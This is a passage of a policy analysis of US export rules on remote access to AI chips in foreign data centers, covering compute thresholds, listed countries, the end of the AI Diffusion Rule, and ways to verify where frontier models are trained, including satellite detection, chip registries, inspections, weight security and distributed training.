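The threshold is tighter for running models. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025 its chatbot and paid services used an average of 227 servers with eight H800s each. That is about 1,800 chips, well over twice the limit, for one of the most popular AI services in the world at the time. Models have since come to need more computing power, partly because they reason longer before answering, so a popular Chinese service would probably need a licence to serve its foreign users from rented American chips.

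All the large rentals in the press reports far exceeded the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, their total was 38 million TPP. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta totaled about 92 million TPP, and the Osaka cluster was more than forty times the threshold.

Each newer chip uses up more of the allowance. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit, and they fit in three racks. For 16-bit training, those 200 chips are about a third slower than 757 H100s, so a developer training at this precision would get more computation under the threshold from H100s.

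### Licences for five more countries

A seller now also needs a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Section 744.24 addresses remote use, such as someone in Beijing using chips in Johor. The country requirement lets BIS review a buyer before the chips arrive and ask whether the buyer's data center exists and has enough electricity to run them. An operator in Singapore that rents only to local banks raises no concern under § 744.24, but its suppliers still need licences.

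Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore bring 10,000 H100s to Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian or German company there would need one. Microsoft would still need a licence under § 744.24 if it knew the chips were going into a data center that would supply Chinese companies above the threshold.

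BIS also tightened its rules for foundries and chip packaging companies. They generally have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data center AI chip under 3A090.a unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", or they can overcome the presumption another way. The new rule removes some of those other ways, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. A company that can't import Nvidia chips into one of the affected countries will find it harder to have its own chips made in Taiwan instead.

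BIS says that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, add licence requirements or downgrade its status under the EAR. BIS may also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the EAR, eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. A company sending 5,000 H100s to Warsaw no longer depends on BIS's promise to overlook a licence requirement, because the worldwide requirement is gone. For exporters to Riyadh, the October 2023 requirement is back. (The official text has "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.)

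BIS kept two parts: the license exception that lets factories assemble and test AI hardware for use elsewhere, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. Section 744.24 would be much weaker without that worldwide scope, because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan.

BIS also removed 4E091, the classification for the weights of large closed models. A Chinese company's American subsidiary can therefore train a frontier model in Virginia and send the weights to Beijing without a licence, unless the controls on military and intelligence uses apply. The rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from training on American chips remotely, but its main requirement does not cover the United States, which has the most such chips.

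### The status of the Data Center VEU

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule has almost certainly also removed the legal basis for two authorizations in the approval program for foreign data centers, Universal and National VEU, along with their ceilings and security annex. The rule created both authorizations, and BIS says it is rescinding the worldwide licence requirement and the "other regulatory changes" that came with it.

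The rule's effect on the original Data Center VEU is less clear, because BIS created that program in a separate rule in October 2024. The November rule amends part 748, which contains the program's provisions, but BIS's summary does not mention the program. If the amendments only undo the January 2025 changes, the 2024 wording returns, and an operator in Muscat can again apply on the terms described earlier. If they remove the data center provisions, validated status is available only under the older program for factories and similar sites. An operator would need to check the amended § 748.15 and Supplement No. 8 before spending money on an application.

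The program may be available again, but its ban on activities described in part 744 now covers § 744.24, so a limit on Chinese customers applies even if BIS does not write one into an operator's letter.

The program would also fit the new list of countries poorly because, on King & Spalding's reading, it did not cover Malaysia or Singapore. Suppliers of data centers there now need licences, but the sites where the approval that replaces those licences would be most useful would still not qualify for it.

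### Disputes over earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". The issue matters to operators like those in Jakarta and Osaka because they can be fined for earlier deployments that broke the rules at the time, but not for those that only became subject to licensing in November 2026.

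The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give the operators a strong argument. In them, BIS said that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and companies signed contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars on that understanding. In October 2023 BIS acknowledged the concern about rented computing power and asked for suggestions, which would have been odd if it thought such rentals already needed a licence. Members of Congress also kept proposing a law to cover them.

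BIS could reply that the opinions concerned the service and did not guarantee that a company could import chips for any purpose. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had warned operators about military uses. If a Chinese company picks the hardware, pays for it in advance and takes every chip in the building for five years, it may be more accurate to call that company the end user than a cloud customer. In that case, the headquarters test could have applied all along. This argument is plausible for some of the largest deals but weak for an operator that rents to many customers by the hour.

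The demand that existing providers obtain a licence raises a related difficulty, because BIS regulates exports, reexports and transfers. If a site in Osaka received its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since, it is hard to see which of these happens in February 2027. BIS threatens such a site with "future export restrictions", which it could impose whether or not the site had broken a rule. The threat may be as effective as a legal duty for an operator that needs new chips every year, but an operator that is happy with the chips it has could ignore it.

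### Counting across sites and customers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Linked facilities are counted together because an operator could otherwise divide 7,000 H100s among ten buildings on one campus and call each a separate data center. The 2022 supercomputer definition never resolved this problem.

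But the large cloud companies link their data centers worldwide, mostly for reasons unrelated to training. Suppose Chinese companies are using 800 of one cloud company's H100s, 100 in each of eight countries. Nobody could efficiently train a large model on them, yet if the sites count as linked, the cloud company exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest, which would make their networks less efficient.

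A Chinese developer can use the rule's definition in the opposite way by renting from several companies. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators in Europe, no operator is over the limit, and the operators might not know about one another. Running at the same 40 percent of their peak speed, the 7,000 chips could perform 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Connecting them for a single training run would be slow and expensive, and might make the data centers "linked". But the developer could run a finished model or test many small ones without connecting them. BIS could have counted by customer, as it did with purchases under the AI Diffusion Rule, but then each operator would have needed to know what its competitors were selling to the same customer.

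It is also unclear whether the operator should count each customer's use separately or add them together. BIS's preamble refers to providing computing power to "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries, whereas Morrison Foerster describes service to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 100 H100s in the same building would together exceed the threshold, though each would be far below it. The word "aggregate" favours adding their use together, and a cautious operator will do so.

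### The work of knowing a customer

BIS requires data centers to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A French start-up with a 15 percent Chinese shareholder can rent 5,000 chips without a licence, but BIS still expects the operator to find out about the shareholder.

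Operators have some reason to object. A bank has many staff and long experience in checking customers against official registers, while a cloud company may have thousands of customers who signed up with a credit card, some of whom resell what they rent. The rule also refers to indirect access. If the French start-up sells access to its own model, and Chinese companies send it millions of requests a day, it could be indirectly supplying them with computing power. Under a broad reading of the rule, the operator would be responsible for its customer's customers.

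The threshold answers part of this objection. Renting 758 H100s at $3 per chip-hour costs about $20 million a year, so no single customer reaches that level with just a credit card and a false name. An operator can concentrate its checks on resellers and its few dozen largest accounts. Companies can still split a large rental among several fronts, as smugglers of physical chips do, and even careful operators will sometimes miss this.

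### The choice of countries

BIS gave the same short reason for all five countries, and it fits some better than others. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore appear repeatedly in reports of rented or diverted chips. Brazil is a less obvious choice, although TikTok announced plans in 2025 for a very large data center in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Japan, which has the largest reported rental, is not on the list. This is consistent if the list is only about physical diversion, since § 744.24 covers the Osaka cluster regardless of its location. But BIS has published no diversion figures that would allow a comparison of Thailand with, for example, India.

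The exemption for American companies will probably cause the most resentment. BIS can defend it by arguing that a US parent company is within easy reach of American courts and has a great deal to lose. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets, and Malaysian officials will probably see that advantage as intended. The threat of import restrictions may secure their cooperation, but it may also encourage them to buy some of their chips from Huawei, as Oracle warned when the AI Diffusion Rule came out.

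### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule, and its summary did not suggest that anyone else had written it.

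BIS did not explain why it disclosed this. It may have wanted to give credit, or to distance itself from a text that its own staff would have written differently. The disclosure probably has little effect on the rule's validity, since BIS issued the rule under its own authority and other departments routinely comment on drafts. The practical concern is that when operators ask what "linked" and "significant" mean, BIS licensing officers will have to interpret wording they did not choose. The Treasury also led the American side in the 2025 trade talks with China, so companies have reason to wonder whether case-by-case review will depend on the state of those talks, as additions to the Entity List already have.

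In Congress, critics of chip sales to China immediately supported the rule. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule "an important step". BIS used its powers under the 2018 act to issue the 132-page rule without first giving companies notice and a chance to comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing providers must have their licences.

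## What site rules can verify about where frontier models are trained

To enforce a rule about a data center, BIS has to know that the site exists, how many chips it holds, who owns them, who uses them and sometimes for what. Each is generally harder to establish than the one before. Researchers can spot most very large sites in satellite images, but nobody can tell from outside whether a site's chips are training a model.

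### Where the large sites are

The most widely quoted figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, which draws on public information about roughly 500 AI clusters from 2019 to 2025. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset and China 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, long important in conventional supercomputing, had very little.

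The sample was uneven and covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese operators have had good reason since 2022 to keep quiet about clusters of American chips. Pilz and colleagues still thought the overall distribution was representative. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated and refers readers to a newer one, which relies heavily on satellite images.

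The newer database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The researchers find a site through news, company statements or satellite images, then study its building permits and cooling equipment. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers draw. The researchers estimate the number of chips from the power and the owner's known chip purchases. About 80 percent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

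Epoch AI's *Data centers* database is a poor guide to national shares because it began with a focus on the United States, where local governments often publish permits, but it is more useful for individual sites. Its four largest sites by power are all American, led by an Amazon site in Indiana with 1,037 megawatts. The fifth, with 473 megawatts, is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match their speed), with a median of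 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 9 percent.

### What export rules can explain

Export rules explain little of America's lead over its allies. British, German and Japanese companies could buy AI chips for use at home without a licence throughout this period, yet they built few large clusters. Money and electricity explain the lead better. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, and American projects move faster than those in most other countries. Developers build where they can get power soon, and limited grid capacity may still slow them in the United States.

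The effect on China is clearer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips, with 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the site with the most computing power in the database, has 946 megawatts and the capacity of 1.1 million H100s. The Chinese site therefore gets about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt, which suggests that its main constraint is the quality of its chips. American controls are one reason Huawei cannot have better chips made in Taiwan, but those controls apply to chips and chipmaking, so the comparison does not measure the effect of rules on data centers.

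China's share also depends on licensing decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. BIS approved about 880,000 chips for China in the six months of licence records that Congress published. If all of them had been H200s and had arrived, they would have increased China's total computing power by about half from its level at the end of 2025, which includes the median estimate for smuggling.

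There is hardly any evidence on the effect of the site rules themselves. The approval programs of 2024 and 2025 barely operated, and the remote access rule is only weeks old. The earlier controls may have indirectly caused Johor's growth, since Chinese companies that could not import chips had a reason to rent them nearby. But Johor also has cheap land and lies next to Singapore, which restricted new data centers for several years. The location data cannot separate these causes.

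### Counting the chips

An inspector inside a declared site can count its chips fairly easily. Satellite images are much too imprecise for this. Estimates based on them can be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so a site with 10,000 H100s might appear to hold anywhere from 7,000 to 14,000.

A count is valid only for the day of the visit, so researchers who design verification for international AI agreements want to track chips continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such verification proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests security cameras, custody records, and checking a building's design for hidden rooms, a method used in nuclear inspections.

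Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a site must be before it can be identified by its cooling equipment. The table combines their findings with the TPP of the same number of H100s.

| H100s | Power | Aggregate TPP | Cooling visible from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | 158 million | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for a building this size | Usually, unless the operator hides it |
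| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | 15.8 million | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel | Probably not |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | 1.6 million | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | No |

One automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. BIS's threshold for serving Chinese companies, 12 million TPP, equals the performance of 758 H100s, which need less than 1 megawatt. BIS therefore has little chance of discovering a site near that threshold by looking for it, and has to rely on sales records, informants and the operator's honesty.

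Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. Trade statistics can reveal discrepancies, but not where the chips went. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### Owners and customers

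An inspector learns little about ownership by looking at servers. The site may have invoices and a list of assets, but BIS's headquarters test depends on the ultimate parent company, which is identified in company registers and shareholder agreements kept elsewhere. Ownership can also change without any chips moving, when a buyer acquires the company that owns them.

The industry's concentration makes verification easier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Their ownership is the hardest to establish, and there are enough of them for several frontier training clusters.

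The customer is harder to identify than the owner. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because rental agreements are often secret. An inspector with access to the operator's records can see which account used which chips, when, and who paid. Comparing the hours billed with the hours the chips ran can reveal use that the operator left out of the records. But the records identify only the account holder, who may be acting for someone else.

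Know-your-customer checks are meant to address this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like them, the US government cannot know how China is using computing power. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks for computing providers. The reason may be that enforcing an agreement to ban a certain kind of training requires knowing what the chips are doing, whoever the customer is. BIS's November 2026 rule instead depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a customer can evade it with a false identity.

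Changing the chips would not solve the problem. Under one proposal, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its digital licence. This could disable a stolen or smuggled chip, but a licensed chip would run just as well for a disguised customer in Beijing as for a bank in Kuala Lumpur.

### Is it training?

Training a model usually looks different from serving it to users, even when observed from outside the chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips work steadily and exchange results at regular intervals. A chatbot's workload rises and falls with demand, and its servers constantly receive requests from outside. Measurements of power and network traffic can therefore help an inspector guess what a cluster is doing.

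Guesses about whether a site is training a model or serving users are becoming less reliable. A developer can improve a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. Much of the computing in this kind of training goes into generating the answers, which is also what a model does for its users. An operator that wants to mislead an inspector could make training and serving users look even more alike.

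Researchers have proposed that operators provide stronger evidence by declaring their training runs and keeping the data, the code and copies of the model saved at different stages. An inspector would then rerun a few segments of the training and check whether the results matched the operator's records. This can expose a false description of a declared run, but it cannot reveal an undeclared one.

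*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to detect undeclared runs. An inspector's equipment would capture all traffic entering or leaving the data center, record the time, and compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. If it does, the inspector has good reason to believe nothing else was running. The method does not determine whether the declared work is allowed, and it fails if traffic can bypass the equipment.

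*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why verification work concentrates on large training runs. People understand the dangers of AI too poorly to define dangerous development, so inspectors can't look for it directly, and the report uses the size of a training run as a proxy. It would first exclude hardware that could not support a large run, to spare its owners the cost of verification, and then verify what the remaining hardware is doing.

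BIS does not require any of these techniques at foreign data centers, so an inspector would have trouble disproving an operator's claim that its chips run only exempt recommendation systems. Verifying that chips are switched off is much easier, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt.

### Who would do the checking

BIS checks exported goods by visiting their recipients. An analyst in the United States selects a shipment, and an export control officer goes to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. The result can be favorable, unfavorable or "unverified", which means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access.

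From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports in that period, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The annual number rose from 84 in 2020 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174 in 2024. These figures cover goods of all kinds, so only some of the checks can have involved AI chips.

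The auditors found 99 of the 642 cases still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of the checks and had not closed the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not added Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results to its internal watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit. The agency agreed to improve its supervision, but its case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so staff have to go through the cases one by one.

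An earlier audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus found similar problems. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One analyst looked back 12 months for suspicious shipments, while another looked back up to five years. Of 157 completed checks the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. For seven of them, BIS could not find any documents, including the officer's report.

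BIS is small for what it has to do. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) lists 218 licensing positions and 247 in enforcement. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* puts the enforcement budget at $87 million for fiscal year 2025. That would buy about 3,500 AI chips at $25,000 each. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million. The request includes 40 export control officers abroad, a large addition to the dozen or so posted there in 2024.

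Adding officers would not necessarily enable BIS to inspect data centers. Staff from the Commerce Department's export promotion agency do some of BIS's checks, and GAO, the audit agency of Congress, warned in a review of firearms exports that BIS could not be sure these staff were qualified or impartial. Interpreting a cloud company's access logs is harder than confirming that a shipment of rifles has reached a dealer.

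Still, a small inspectorate can check large AI sites more easily than ordinary exports. Fewer than a hundred sites hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power, and most of those are in the United States. A few dozen trained people could visit every very large foreign site each year, if the host governments let them in. They could not do the same for sites near the 12 million TPP threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

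### How secure is an approved site?

A site that stores a frontier model's weights is a target for thieves, and the protection it needs depends on who they are. The best-known scale of protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers each one should stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
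|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

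BIS has never written its requirements in these terms. The 2024 program set no minimum, so BIS could in principle have required any level in an approval letter. The January 2025 annex was much more specific. Its requirements for the FedRAMP High standard, staff vetting and limits on outgoing data together probably came closest to level 3, with some measures aimed at stronger attackers. But an auditor who certifies that a site meets such a standard confirms only that certain protections are in place, not that they would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

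Level 3 is too low if the concern is that China might steal a frontier model. Protecting the weights from a state agency with a serious interest in them requires level 4 or 5, and Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would probably take help from national security agencies. At a foreign site, the host government also controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply. The January 2025 annex required a plan to prevent seizure of the chips. But the regulation that now exempts G42 and the American companies in the Emirates from licensing sets no security standard for their data centers, so the public cannot tell which level those sites meet.

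A site that runs only less advanced models may not need level 4. To match the protection to the model, BIS would have to know which models are at the site, and it has had less reason to ask since it removed the control on weights in November 2026.

### Training across distant sites

Site rules assume that a large training run happens at one site, or at a few closely connected sites, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data at every step.

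Google DeepMind has considerably reduced the amount of communication needed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data. The model's parameters are split into 24 fragments. At each step, a learner sends one fragment to a central program, which combines it with the corresponding fragments from the other learners and sends back an updated version while the learners keep training. Each step therefore transfers a 24th as much data as sending all the parameters would. For a trillion-parameter model, that is about 83 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under two seconds instead of 40.

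*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports the training of a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over such connections. In tests, models trained this way performed almost as well as those trained ordinarily, averaging 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks against 64.4 percent. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

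Training with separate learners also tolerates hardware failures better. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. Conventional training spent 58 percent if it could continue without the failed chips and 27 percent if it could not.

These experiments are far below the frontier. The largest run described in detail trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the 10^26 at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The physical experiments used thousands of chips, while the simulation modeled a million. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that earlier studies had rarely examined how such models perform after fine-tuning. The DeepMind team reports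 no harm to later training and finds that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. But nobody has publicly shown a frontier model trained over ordinary long-distance connections.

Companies with their own fast fiber between sites have less need for such methods, but they also keep building larger individual sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This suggests that distance still matters, because developers would otherwise have less reason to put a million chips in Memphis.

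Thresholds tied to one building will become less useful if distributed training keeps improving. The 2022 supercomputer definition would be affected most because it only covers computing power within a limited volume. Better methods would also make it more practical to combine chips rented from several operators, each below the November 2026 threshold. Controls on the chips themselves would keep working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that custody records and whistleblowers would too, since they do not depend on a cluster's size.

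Distributed training also makes a model's training location less clear, because a company could train one model in Texas, Johor and Abu Dhabi at the same time. The January 2025 annex covered this case by restricting even part of a frontier training run in a capped country. BIS has since rescinded that restriction, and no comparable general rule has replaced it.

### Safety governance or trade and security policy?

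None of the site rules in force requires anyone to test a model. A company that can get the chips may train a model with dangerous abilities without BIS asking about it, and the rules may also keep chips from companies that want them for something harmless.

The government mostly describes the controls as security policy. The inspector general presents BIS's recent amendments as a response to China's use of civilian technology to modernize its military, and GAO says the chip controls are meant to limit China's development of military AI. Trade also plays a growing part. The government takes a share of chip sales to China, and American cloud companies have exemptions that their foreign competitors lack.

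People who see the rules as safety governance make two main arguments. The first is that if fewer companies and countries can train frontier models, governments have longer to understand each generation of models before it spreads. BIS gave this as one of its reasons for the AI Diffusion Rule. The second argument is that any future agreement to limit dangerous AI would need many of the same tools. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips, and a registry of chip locations would be much easier to set up if operators already reported their inventories to BIS.

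The main weakness of both arguments is that the rules apply abroad. About three-quarters of the computing power in the best-known dataset was in the United States, where a company needs no export licence to install chips and train any model. Some of the safety proposals would be far stricter and apply to every country that joined. One would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, and an American company could not comply by moving its chips from Malaysia to Texas.

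There is also disagreement about whether the controls make such an agreement more or less likely. China would have to admit inspectors to its data centers and surely would demand access to American ones in return. Controls that keep China behind may give it a reason to negotiate, since it could ask for chips in exchange. They may equally convince Beijing that verification is another way to hold it back, and encourage it to build a chip industry that no foreign registry covers.

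As they stand, the site rules are better described as trade and security policy than as safety policy. They can serve safety indirectly if the companies they favour are more careful than the ones they exclude, but BIS does not check this. BIS already attaches conditions to licences, and it could probably use that existing power to require a foreign site's operator to have frontier models evaluated before training continues past a certain point. The same model trained in the United States would still need no evaluation unless Congress passed a law.
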